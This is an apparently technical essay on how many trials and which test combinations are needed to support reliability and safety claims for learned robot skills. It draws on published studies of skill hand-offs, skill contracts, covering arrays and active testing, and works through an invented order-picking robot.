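Most published work uses far fewer trials. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands that learn, of which 89 reported experiments on real robots. Of those 89, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the papers that state a number per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. Even with no failures, 15 trials give an upper bound of 18.1% on the failure rate, and 10 trials give 25.9%. Benchmarks in simulation can have the same problem. *RoboLab* (2026) runs 10 trials per task, which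 leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It therefore relies on totals across tasks and recommends at least 100 trials for any conclusion about a single task.

Fifty trials per condition is well above the norm, but it suits the Toyota study's purpose of comparing policies better than it suits a claim of high trustworthiness. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to detect there. A robot meant to work alone could succeed in all 50 trials and still fail once in every 17 or 18 orders.

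### What breaks the arithmetic

Every formula so far assumes independent trials. Gao, Gautam and colleagues warn that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. If a gripper pad is slightly loose all afternoon, 100 afternoon trials provide less information than 100 trials spread over several weeks and several repairs. A common correction divides the number of trials by a design effect:

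effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × r)

Here g is the number of trials in each group, such as those run in one afternoon, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 300 trials in ten groups of 30, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of trials to about 77. The zero-failure bound would then be about 4% instead of 1%, although the correction is only approximate for such rare events.

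A team can check whether its failures cluster. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of a robot that practises with little human help, compared attempts made just after a failure with all attempts. The robot placed an object successfully in 8 of 13 attempts that followed a failed placement and in 28 of 47 attempts overall, so the failures did not appear to cluster. But with only 13 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate after a failure runs from about 36% to 82%. A team with no failures cannot tell from its data whether failures would have clustered, so it has to prevent the problem by spreading its trials over days, operators and copies of the robot.

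Reusing the same objects is a common source of correlation between trials. Suppose the invented team picks ten jar designs at random from a large catalogue and grasps each one 30 times. All 300 grasps succeed, and the formula gives a bound of 1% on the failure rate. If the gripper can never hold one in twenty of the catalogue's designs, a random choice of ten would still miss all the bad ones about 60% of the time, and the team would see the same perfect result. For a claim about the whole catalogue, the sample is ten designs, so up to 25.9% of designs could be unsuitable. The team would have to test 59 designs without finding a bad one to lower that bound to 5%.

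Abuelsamen reaches the same conclusion for tests on unfamiliar objects. Testing 20 objects five times each gives 100 trials, but the success rate over all such objects is still known only to within about 20 percentage points. An estimate to within 10 points needs about 93 objects. Forty of the surveyed papers state how many unfamiliar objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer. If the validated domain lists every product by name, however, the team can test them all and use repeated trials to estimate how reliably the robot handles each one.

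Discarded runs are harder for outsiders to spot. Suppose the robot fails 3 orders out of 300 and the team removes all three because the gripper "needed cleaning". The upper bound on the failure rate drops from 2.6% to 1.0%, even though grippers will also get dirty in use. Some exclusions are justified. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) used 200 simulated scenes, and in 5 of them the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. The researchers excluded every completion that took less than a second, which removed the same five scenes for every policy. Without this rule, a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. They also published the rule and checked every remaining success on video. A team can guard against unjustified exclusions by fixing its rules in advance, applying them to successes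 as well as failures, and reporting the result with and without the excluded runs.

Human resets make trials more alike than real orders are. Between trials, a tester typically puts the object back in a good position and returns the arm to its starting pose. This helps keep the trials independent, but it also removes awkward situations that the robot creates for itself, such as a jar left leaning against the shelf edge. The measured rate therefore applies only to orders that begin from a tidy state. Help during a trial is more serious. Any trial with such help should count as a failure, because the invented robot has no one to help it on the night shift.

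A success rate also does not include the time that resets and help take. *Practice Is Not Free* compared two rules for when the robot should try again or ask for help. Their success rates were 78.7% and 65.6%, with widely overlapping intervals. The human time per success differed much more, at 2.3 seconds and 10.4 seconds.

### Scoring safety in the same trials

If a team measures task success in one set of trials and safety in another, the two rates don't determine how often the robot achieves both at once. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI models as planners for a simulated robot arm, with 100 trials for each task. In the two hazardous tasks involving a person, InternVL 2.5 reached the goal in 46% of trials and ended in a safe state in 50%, but did both in only 4%. In the hazardous fire and chemical tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the goal in 32% of trials,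 ended in a safe state in 32%, and did both in 32%. Someone who saw only the separate rates would have ranked InternVL 2.5 above GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini achieved both far more often.

On long tasks, the largest gap between reaching the goal and reaching it safely occurred with GPT-4o as the planner. The robot had to choose a microwave-safe container, put food in it and prepare it for heating, which takes five steps. It reached the goal in 48 of 100 trials and ended in a safe state in 4, but no trial achieved both. With the other four models, it never reached the goal on this task. In a simpler task, the robot had to move a power strip out of the way before watering a plant. With GPT-4o mini, it watered the plant in all 100 trials but never did so safely. With GPT-4o, it also watered the plant every time, and did so safely in 73 trials.

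Separate scores can also make a change look like an improvement when it is not. Zhang and colleagues added instructions to avoid the hazard in four tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of trials that ended safely rose from 66% to 73%, but safe success fell from 59% to 21%, because the robot left many more tasks unfinished. All five models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about newer planners. The benchmark also measures safety only by the final state, so it would miss a danger that arose and passed during a trial. A test on a real robot should therefore record violations throughout each trial.

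When each trial has a single outcome that covers both success and safety, the team can calculate separate bounds from the same data. Suppose the invented order picker fills 294 of 300 orders safely and safely gives up on the other six. If the trials are independent, the upper bound is 3.9% for the rate of orders it fails to fill safely and 1.0% for the rate of unsafe outcomes. The manager can use the first bound to judge how much work may be left for the morning, but the second is far too coarse to rule out rare injuries. For those, the team needs to estimate harm per hour of operation.

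## Why tested skills do not make a tested sequence

The invented order picker runs its six skills in sequence for every order, from driving to the shelf to verifying the result. Unless the robot can recover, one failed skill spoils the order. If the skills fail independently of each other, their success rates multiply:

success rate of the sequence = success rate of skill 1 × skill 2 × … × last skill

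If each skill succeeds 99% of the time, a sequence of six succeeds 94.1% of the time and a sequence of eleven succeeds 89.5% of the time. At 20 orders an hour, the six-skill sequence fails more than once an hour on average. For that sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each skill can fail only about 0.17% of the time. Showing this for one skill takes about 1,790 trials without a failure.

If the skills are independent, the team can pool its results and needs fewer trials. With 299 trials of each skill, the chance of seeing no failures is the sequence's success rate to the power of 299, so a perfect record supports a 99% claim for the sequence. But 299 trials of each of six skills take 1,794 skill runs, the same number as 299 complete orders, which require no assumption about how the skills affect each other. Testing skills separately saves work only when many sequences reuse them. Ten sequences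 of the same six skills would take 2,990 complete runs, while the skill trials would be done once. This makes separate testing attractive for a T4 claim, which covers several tasks or combinations, but it works only if each skill performs as well in every sequence as it did in its own test.

### What one skill leaves for the next

Testers usually start a skill from a tidy scene. In a sequence, the skill starts from the hand-off state, meaning the state of the robot and its surroundings when the previous skill ends.

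Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured the effect with simulated kitchen skills such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. From their usual starting states, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average, so three in a row should succeed about half the time. On the ten worst three-skill sequences, 88.5% of runs got through the first skill, 34.3% through the second and 7.6% through all three. Across the whole benchmark, the average relative drop was still 45% over one hand-off and 51% over two.

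To find the cause, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they reset parts of the simulated scene whenever a run stalled. Without a reset, 9.8% of runs succeeded, and resetting only the arm raised this to 13.2%. Resetting the arm and the drawers gave 21.2%, while resetting the arm and the displaced objects gave 26.8%. With everything back in place, 51.8% succeeded, which is close to what multiplying the individual skills' success rates predicts. The object that the next skill had to handle was usually within about 1 cm of its normal position. Most of the trouble came from things that the next skill was not supposed to touch, such as a drawer left open or a bowl pushed aside. Allowing eight attempts raised success from 35% to 100% from clean starts, but success stayed at zero from the states that the previous skill left behind.

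The robot's own posture can matter too. In *UniCross* (2026), a simulated hand grasps an object, moves it and then turns or shifts it within its fingers. The last phase succeeded less often in the sequence than when tested alone, because in the sequence the hand began that phase pointing downwards or diagonally downwards, whereas the single-skill test used random orientations.

A skill can also meet its own success criterion without leaving the robot in a position to perform the next skill. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that drives towards a can and stops when the can is visible but out of reach. From clean starting states, the simulated robot in the study picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials and put them into containers in 11 of 13. When an AI planner chained the same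 skills for ten household tasks, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the required steps. The two tests judged success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Requiring the robot to stop within arm's reach of its target raised the number of tasks solved from zero to one out of ten. Failed grasps and other control errors remained the most common problem.

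Some errors stay hidden for several steps. Kim and colleagues describe how a mistake in interpreting the scene can go unnoticed until the robot later touches something. If the invented order picker grips a jar slightly too low, the jar may stay upright during the lift and the drive, then tip over in the box. The robot could have put the jar down and tried again at the shelf, but over a nearly full box it may have nowhere to put it.

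Skills on the same robot also share cameras, calibration and often a neural network, so they can fail together. These shared causes can make the product rule underestimate how often a sequence works. Suppose a knocked camera ruins all six skills in a sequence on one day in a hundred, and nothing else goes wrong. Each skill works on 99% of days, and so does the sequence, but the product rule predicts 94.1%. Shared causes are more dangerous when one skill is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If finding the item and verifying it each fail once in 100 orders, the robot will pack a wrong item unnoticed about once in 10,000 orders if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same camera fault causes both.

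### Old skills in new combinations

In *RoboCoach*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations of skills on two real robots, a one-armed Franka and a two-armed AgileX. Each skill, such as picking, placing or pressing, has its own "expert", a small add-on to a shared control model. A router chooses the next step, and a learned judge decides from the camera images when that step is finished.

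To find weak skills, the researchers ran the experts inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would show, and recorded which step first ran out of time. People then demonstrated the two steps that failed most, 50 times in all, and the researchers retrained the experts responsible. After three rounds, success rose from 13.3% to 75.0% on three Franka tasks and from 40.0% to 83.8% on four AgileX tasks.

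The researchers then combined the coached skills into four routes that they had kept out of all the training and tuning.

| Unseen route | Robot | Successes on the coached tasks it draws on | Successes on the unseen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table, then make tea | AgileX | 20/20 and 18/20 | 13/20 |
| Press the green button, then pull the lamp cord | Franka | 14/20 and 17/20 | 3/20 |
| Place two shoes in reverse order, then close the box | AgileX | 12/20 | 5/20 |
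| Press two buttons in reverse order | Franka | 14/20 | 7/20 |

The most striking result is on the second route, where the robot succeeded in 15% of trials. Multiplying the success rates of the two complete coached tasks gives about 60%, and the route needs only part of each task. The last two routes use the same skills as the coached tasks and change only the order. With 20 trials per route, either drop alone could be chance, but together successes fell from 26 in 40 to 12 in 40, which is unlikely to be chance. The coached skills did carry over to some extent, since a single shared policy trained on an equal number of demonstrations failed in all 80 trials.

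The experts may not be the only cause of the drop, because the new routes were also unfamiliar to the judge and the router. The judge affects every hand-off, and a wrong switch can ruin the rest of the route. In a test on recorded video, the judge marked 18 of 110 unfinished steps as complete and failed to detect 9 of 110 finished ones.

A planner that chooses the order of the skills adds another source of failure. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that direct one to three simulated robots through missions of 10 to 90 skills. Even the strongest models failed a substantial share of the missions that had no changes to the instructions and no deliberately introduced faults. The invented order picker avoids this problem by always running its six skills in the same order.

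### Contracts between skills

Engineers can make hand-offs explicit by writing a contract for each skill. The contract states the conditions the skill needs at the start and those it guarantees at the end. The idea comes from classical planning. In an example from Quartey, picking up a book needs a free gripper and a book within reach, and its effect is that the robot holds the book. A planner can then look for a sequence in which the effects of each action provide what the next one needs. In a sequence of tested skills, every hand-off must satisfy:

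what skill 1 guarantees, plus whatever is still true from before → what skill 2 needs

The arrow means that the next skill must be able to start from every state the guarantee allows, including unusual ones. The contract must also list what a skill leaves unchanged, because the formula includes what is "still true from before". The open drawers in the study by Wagh and colleagues show why this matters. Closing every drawer after use would not always work, because another skill may need the drawer open.

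In *ManiSkillFormer*, Yu, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) used contracts on a real two-armed robot. Each contract specifies which points on an object the cameras must locate and from which direction the gripper may approach, and the software checks conditions before and after each step. If the robot only has to move a cup, it can grip the rim from above or the body from the side. If it will also pour from the cup, only the side grip works, because with a rim grip the arm would collide with itself while tilting. In the full system, an AI model takes the later pouring into account when it writes the contract for the grasp.

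The researchers tested the system on an eleven-step task that involved putting two toy bricks into a cup and a third into a bowl, pouring the cup into a box, and then putting the bowl into the box. The full system finished 5 of 10 runs, which works out to about 94% success per step. It finished 2 of 10 without contracts and 1 of 10 when the AI model wrote each contract separately. MOKA, an earlier system that plans from points marked on camera images, also finished 1 of 10.

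Survival, the share of runs that had not yet failed after each step, was similarly high for all four versions at the start. It diverged clearly at steps 7 to 9, where the robot grasps, moves and tilts the cup. Without contracts, the robot often gripped the cup in a way that made the tilt impossible, so an error in step 7 ended the run in step 9.

With only ten runs per version, two equally good versions would produce results as far apart as 5 and 1 about one time in seven. But the results on other tasks fit the same explanation. In pouring alone, the full system succeeded in 14 of 17 trials, while the version with separately written contracts succeeded in 10 of 17. When moving six objects one after another, where each grasp hardly depends on the last, both versions finished 6 of 10 runs. The full system's average of 89% for moving a single object predicts about 50% for six, so the product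 rule worked reasonably well there. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats coordinating skills in general as estimating and maximising the success probability of the whole sequence, which can mean accepting a slightly harder grasp to make a later step easier.

### One hand-off worked through

The invented order picker has to grasp a jar, carry it, and stand it upright in a small box. Suppose its team writes these contracts for grasping and placing, with invented figures throughout. The contract for carrying guarantees that the grip does not change.

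| Variable | Grasping guarantees | Placing needs | Does the guarantee cover the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force | 15–25 N | At least 12 N | Yes |
| Jar's distance from the middle of the fingers | At most 5 mm | At most 8 mm | Yes |
| Tilt of the jar | At most 5° | At most 10° | Yes |

The hand-off satisfies both contracts, but neither specifies the grasp angle, the direction from which the gripper holds the jar. On most shelves the robot grips jars from above. Where the shelf board above is too close, it grips them from the front, with the gripper horizontal. Both count as successful grasps, but the team tested placing only with grips from above. When the robot lowers a jar held from the front, the gripper hits the side of the box. Turning the gripper downwards to avoid this would lay the jar on its side.

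Suppose each of two skills succeeds in 99% of its own trials, but 30% of the first skill's grips come from the front, and the second skill fails after a front grip. Multiplying the two success rates gives an expected success rate of 98% of orders for the pair. The actual rate is 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%. More trials of either skill, run the same way, would not reveal the problem.

Once the team adds the grasp angle to both contracts, it can see the mismatch without running a trial. It can then allow only grips from above and give up the cramped shelves, develop a way to place jars held from the front, or add a skill that changes the grip on the way. Published contracts can have the same kind of gap. Rui and colleagues propose templates for checking whether the next skill is ready to start. Their template for putting an object into a container requires that the robot holds the object,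 that the container is within reach and that its opening looks suitable, but it doesn't specify how the robot should hold the object.

### Contracts that hold only most of the time

A learned skill cannot guarantee its result every time, so its contract needs a failure rate. If a skill's failure rate is below some limit from every starting state its contract permits, the limits can simply be added:

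failure rate of the sequence ≤ limit for skill 1 + limit for skill 2 + … + limit for the last skill

This holds even if the failures are related. For six skills with a limit of 0.17% each, the limits add up to about 1%, almost the same as the product rule gives. The condition "from every starting state" is hard to establish, because a test measures an average over the states the testers chose. Suppose the invented robot fails to place 0.1% of well-centred jars but 2% of jars that are 4 to 5 mm off centre. If a worn finger pad causes most jars to arrive off centre, the failure rate could approach 2% even though every hand-off still satisfies the contract.

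*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. In one simulated example, a car brakes automatically for the vehicle ahead. The contracts require the sensors to measure the distance accurately, the controller to brake fully when the distance is too short, and the brakes to slow the car by a given amount. Engineers can prove that the controller meets its contract, test whether the sensors meet theirs, and supply a proof that the contracts together prevent a collision. The software records which evidence supports each part of the conclusion.

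This method gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. It accepted the sensor makers' specifications for some conditions and concentrated the tests on the rest, so the guarantee depends on those specifications being correct. The method also reduces the work of updating the system, since engineers need to retest or re-prove only the parts that have changed.

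### When results for single skills can be combined

The evidence for combining results is better when developers prepare each skill for the states it will receive. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. They ran each finished skill 500 times, saved the states in which it succeeded, and trained the next skill from those states. In 450 runs of the full sequence, 20 failed at reaching, 38 at grasping and 6 at lifting. Among the runs that got as far as each skill, the success rates were 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%, which multiply to 85.8%.

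Rates counted in this way always multiply to the success rate of the sequence, whether or not the skills affect each other, so the useful comparison is with the skills tested alone. Those succeeded in 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7% of trials. Each rate differs by less than three percentage points from the same skill's rate in the sequence, and Nouri and colleagues conclude that little was lost at the hand-offs. But the rates for single skills multiply to 90.7%, so the sequence failed in 14.2% of runs, compared with the 9.3% expected from the separate tests. Part of the gap arose in reaching, the first skill, which has no hand-off before it. Agreement this close is enough to identify the weakest skill, but not to support a claim of 99% success.

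The skills could also be reused. When Nouri and colleagues added a fourth skill, which stacks the cube on another one, they left the first three unchanged and trained the new one from states in which lifting had succeeded. The first three still succeeded in 385 of 450 runs, although the robot could now retry. The new skill succeeded in 322 of those 385. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead steers the end of one skill towards the states from which the next was trained to start.

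These results suggest that a team can combine evidence from single skills when four conditions hold:

- It tested each skill from the states that the previous skill produces, in about the same proportions.
- Each skill succeeds about as often within the sequence as it does alone.
- It also tested whatever the skills share, such as cameras, calibration and the judge that switches between them.
- The order of the skills is fixed, or the planner that chooses it has been tested too.

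The second condition can be checked only by running the whole sequence. Twenty runs were enough to expose the large drops in *RoboCoach*, but they would rarely reveal a fall from 99% to 98%. To claim 99% for a new combination, a team therefore has to run the combination itself or show that it has already tested the skills from the hand-off states that the combination produces. It also needs complete runs when success depends on something unmeasured at the hand-off, such as how firmly a jar sits in the gripper, or on something that builds up over the sequence, such as heat in a motor.

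Tests of single skills are more useful for deciding what to do after an update. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) swapped different trained versions of the same skill into simulated sequences. In a task where two arms fit a peg into a hole, one version succeeded in 88% of trials alone and the others in at most 32%. Including the best version changed the sequence's success rate by up to 52 percentage points. The researchers then judged whether each of 48 updates had made the sequence worse. Single-skill tests gave the correct answer in 75% of cases, as did rerunning the whole sequence. Using the single-skill results when they were clear, and rerunning the sequence only when they were close, gave the correct answer in 81% of cases with half the testing effort. A team can use such tests to reject a bad update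 early, but being wrong about one time in five is far too often to support a claim of high trustworthiness.

Contracts also reduce the number of things to check. If a robot had six skills that could follow each other in any order, there would be 30 possible hand-offs but 720 orders that use each skill once. Testing the 30 hand-offs takes much less work, but it can miss problems that appear more than one step later, such as a cup grip that holds during the move but fails during the tilt. The team still has to choose some complete sequences to run.

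## Choosing which combinations of tasks and conditions to test

The invented order picker's working conditions change from order to order. They vary by five factors with four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Running 50 orders in each would take 51,200 orders, or 2,560 hours at 20 orders an hour. The team can test only a small share of the combinations, so it needs a good way to choose them.

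The simplest method, which Gao and colleagues use in their taxonomy, is to start from a standard case and change one factor at a time. For the order picker this takes 16 cases, the standard one plus three alternatives for each factor. But none of these cases tests glass jars in dim light, so the team would not find out if the robot drops jars only in that combination.

### Covering every pair of values

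The simplest kind of covering array is a set of test cases in which every pair of values from different factors appears at least once. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a small example with four factors of two values each. Testing every combination would take 16 cases, but five well-chosen cases cover all the pairs.

The order picker's five factors form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the array has to contain 160 pairs of values. Each case contains ten of them, so at least 16 cases are necessary, and in this example 16 are enough. Changing one factor at a time also takes 16 cases but includes only 70 of the pairs.

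The team can build the array in four steps:

1. Draw a grid with the object classes as rows and the containers as columns. Each of the 16 cells is one case, so every object already meets every container.
2. Give each cell a shelf height, so that every height appears once in each row and once in each column.
3. Add a lighting level by the same rule, and make sure that no two cells have the same height and the same lighting.
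4. Add the distance to the nearest person by the same rule, without repeating a pairing with height or with lighting.

The three numbers in each cell of the resulting table stand for the values of shelf height, lighting and nearest person, in the order the domain description lists them.

| Object class (invented example) | Small box | Large box | Plastic tote | Padded bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
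| Tin | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| Plastic bottle | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| Glass jar | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

For example, "3, 2, 1" in the last row stands for an order in which the robot takes a jar from a shelf at 1.0–1.5 m and puts it in a large box, in light of 100–200 lux, with a person 1–2 m away.

Filling such a grid by trial and error can lead to dead ends. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) describes a formula that avoids them. Each case corresponds to a straight line in an arithmetic with only four numbers. Four of the factors take the line's height at four different points, and the fifth takes its slope. Two lines with different slopes meet at one point, and parallel lines never meet, so no two cases share more than one value. This means no pair of values repeats, so the 16 cases, with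 ten pairs each, cover all 160 possible pairs. Using curves with a squared term instead of lines gives 4³ = 64 cases, which contain every triple of values exactly once.

With 50 orders per case, testing every pair of values takes 800 orders (40 hours), and testing every triple takes 3,200 orders (160 hours). The number of cases needed grows slowly as a team adds factors. Twelve factors with four values each have nearly 17 million combinations, but Colbourn and colleagues found an array of 24 cases that contains every pair of values.

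A failure in one case does not show what caused it. If the robot drops jars in the plastic-tote case, the cause may be the dim light, the tote, or a combination of these with the shelf height. To find out, the team has to run more trials, changing one factor at a time from the case that failed.

### How many factors a failure needs

The 16 cases contain only 160 of the 640 triples, so they will miss a failure that occurs only with one of the missing triples. Suppose the invented robot drops jars only when it takes them from the top shelf in the dimmest light. It will pass all 16 cases, because the only case with a jar on the top shelf uses the brightest light. The 64-case array includes the combination that causes the drop. Testers who choose a small array are therefore assuming that failures come from interactions of few factors.

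Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, tested this assumption by counting how many conditions had to occur together to trigger real software failures. They could do this for 109 medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected the flaw in 97% of them, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

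The results were less favourable for Remote Agent, the system in their review that most resembles a robot's planner. This software planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs detected over 80% of the planning flaws in two classes, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing pairs of conditions is not enough, because many failures appear only when more than two conditions hold at once. It recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. In several studies this detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found, though that is not guaranteed. For the order picker, covering every combination of four factors would take 256 cases, a quarter of the full grid.

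Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A robot meets neither condition. Shelf height is continuous, so a jar at 0.98 m, just under the next board, may be much harder to reach than one at 0.75 m, although both fall in the 0.5–1.0 m range. The robot's behaviour also depends on sequences of events, as the problems at hand-offs between skills show. Many software faults appear every time their conditions occur, but a robot may fail only some of the time under the same conditions. Fifty test orders have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate is 5%, but only about a 40% chance if it is 1%.

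Learned models may fail only under particular combinations of more than two factors. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures, a technology on which many robot control models build. They changed each of 1,500 questions in 400 ways, combining a type and strength of image damage with a type and strength of text error. In one example, slightly blurring the picture or slightly garbling the question alone did not affect the answer, but doing both changed it from black to brown.

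Wan and Wang then looked at questions that had passed under each change alone but failed under at least one combination. Testing 25 cases, enough to cover all pairs of the four factors, revealed about 53% of these questions for one model and 57% for another. Trying the strongest changes first revealed 65% and 68% with the same number of tests. Pair coverage tests every pair, but it doesn't prioritize the combinations most likely to cause failures.

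With robots, pair coverage has at least exposed gross failures quickly. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, combined templates such as "put … on …" with the objects in a simulated kitchen. Covering the pairs reduced 234 possible instructions to 90, and they ran the 87 that were not already standard tasks. All four control models they tested could carry out the ten standard instructions, but none completed any of the 24 new ones that an AI model had labelled feasible. In 43 of the 87 trials, OpenVLA, one of the four models, carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the one it was given. Since every new instruction labelled feasible failed, almost any selection would have revealed the problem, so this experiment is not evidence that covering pairs is enough.

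### Pair coverage in training

Better evidence about pairs comes from a study of how robots learn, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. The researchers trained some control models on demonstrations of all 64 tasks and others on only 16, chosen so that every pair of values, such as a particular object and a particular container, appeared exactly once. They repeated the training with three random seeds and ran 30 trials per task for each seed. The models trained on 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the 48 tasks they had never seen, compared with 78.6% of trials overall for the models trained on all 64.

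Covering each value but not the pairs worked far less well. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on four tasks, in which each object, container and button appeared once, it succeeded in 0.4% of trials on the other 60 tasks. Further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%. One demonstration is very little data for learning a new movement, so the model had probably already learned the movements but not which ones to use for an unfamiliar instruction.

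This result concerns the combinations a robot trains on. Using it to choose test cases requires inferring that, if a model trained on all the pairs does as well on new combinations as on old ones, test cases that contain all the pairs should also give a fair picture of the untested combinations. That is plausible, but similar averages can hide individual combinations that fail badly. The models also failed more than one trial in five, so the study cannot show whether the pattern would hold for a robot that fails once in a hundred. Some of the evidence on new sequences of skills is much less encouraging.

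A team that trains its robot on a covering array should at least test it on a different one. The order picker's 1,024 combinations divide into 64 separate arrays of 16 cases, each containing every pair, so the team doesn't need to reuse any cases.

Wang and colleagues also studied instructions in which the first step depends on the second. The arm had to put one object into a container and then a second object into a different container. The instruction named both objects but only the second container, so the arm had to consider the second step to choose the first container correctly. Every training set had 12 tasks, but the sets covered 12, 9, 6 or 4 of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container. When trained on fewer pairs, the arm succeeded less often on new combinations and more often put the first object into the container meant for the second.

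Covering only some pairs was therefore not enough when the missing pairs determined the correct action. The experiment does not show that covering every pair would fail, but Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may require covering combinations of more than two factors. In the invented jar hand-off, for example, the space above the jar on the shelf determined whether the jar would fit upright into the box. A team that knows of such a dependence should test all 64 combinations of object, shelf height and container, which the 64-case array includes.

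### Choosing each trial from earlier results

A covering array is fixed before the first trial, so the team keeps following it even when early results point to a weak spot. In active testing, a statistical model predicts the robot's performance over the whole space of factors, and the tester uses it to pick the next trial. The procedure of Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, has five steps:

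1. Run a first batch of trials under randomly chosen conditions (30 in their experiments).
2. Fit the statistical model to the results. For every combination of conditions, it predicts a score and how uncertain that score is.
3. Calculate how much a trial of each untested combination would be expected to teach the model.
4. Run the trial with the highest value and record the score.
5. Refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out (100 trials in all).

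The model can make predictions about untested combinations because it assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores. One of the types that Liao and colleagues tried, a Gaussian process, measures similarity like this:

similarity = exp(−sum over all factors of (difference in the factor ÷ length scale of the factor)²)

The model learns the length scales from the trials. A short length scale means the score changes quickly with that factor, so a result at one table height, for instance, is weak evidence about the result at another. The method that worked best overall used four small neural networks instead. It chose conditions where the networks made confident but conflicting predictions, because a trial there shows which networks are wrong.

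To check the method, Liao and colleagues ran the full grid on a real arm. The arm had to lift a block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the table's height and a camera's position, for 2,331 feasible combinations across the three tasks. They ran each combination once, at about a minute per trial, and scored partial progress as well as success. They then used the recorded results to simulate active and random testing, and compared the predictions with the full grid. Active testing typically matched random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100.

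In the trials, changing the camera position and the table height together lowered the score by roughly as much as the two separate changes combined. This fits the assumption that few factors interact, but the evidence covers only average scores for three factors. The 20 to 40% saving applies to predicting graded scores, and Liao and colleagues did not measure safety. With one trial per combination, the grid would also miss most failures that happen only occasionally under the same conditions.

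A team retesting a robot after an update can also use older results. Wan and Wang ordered their tests by how often other models had failed them. The first ten tests found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the two models mentioned above, compared with about 30% when the strongest changes came first.

### Why active trials give a biased average

The team cannot average actively chosen trials as if they were a random sample, because active testing changes the mix of conditions. Suppose the invented robot fails 30% of the hardest tenth of its orders and 1% of the rest, or 3.9% overall. If active testing assigns half the trials to the hard orders because their results are difficult to predict, the average failure rate in the test will be about 15.5%. If the model's uncertainty about the hard orders drops early and they get only 2% of the trials, the average will be about 1.6%. The usual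 confidence bound does not hold either, because earlier results influence which trials come next.

Weighting can correct the average if the tester picks trials at random with known probabilities and every combination has some chance of selection. It doesn't work if the tester always picks the most informative trial, because that choice isn't random. The tester could instead average the model's predictions over the usage distribution, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the model. Searching for failures in simulation also skews the average, because the search favors difficult conditions.

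The 30 random trials at the start are still a fair sample of the distribution the team drew them from. But even if the robot completes all 30 safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. It is safer to use active testing to find weak spots and then estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

### What 800 clean orders support

Suppose the hypothetical team runs each of the 16 cases in its covering array 50 times and sees no unsafe outcome in the 800 orders. If the trials are independent, these results give several upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe outcome, each for a different claim.

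| Claim about the invented robot | Orders used | Upper bound on unsafe outcomes per order |
|---|---|---|
| On average over the 16 cases, in equal shares | 800 | 0.37% |
| On average over the four cases with glass jars | 200 | 1.5% |
| In one case, chosen before the test | 50 | 5.8% |
| In every one of the 16 cases, all bounds holding together | 50 per case | 10.9% |

The first figure, 1 − 0.05^(1/800), is a pooled bound, so it limits only the average rate of unsafe outcomes across the 16 cases. If the robot caused no unsafe outcomes in 15 cases but caused them in nearly 6% of orders in the 16th, the average would still be about 0.37%. Safe handling of cartons does little to protect someone who works near the robot when it handles jars, so a claim about that case needs the bound for that case alone, which is 5.8%.

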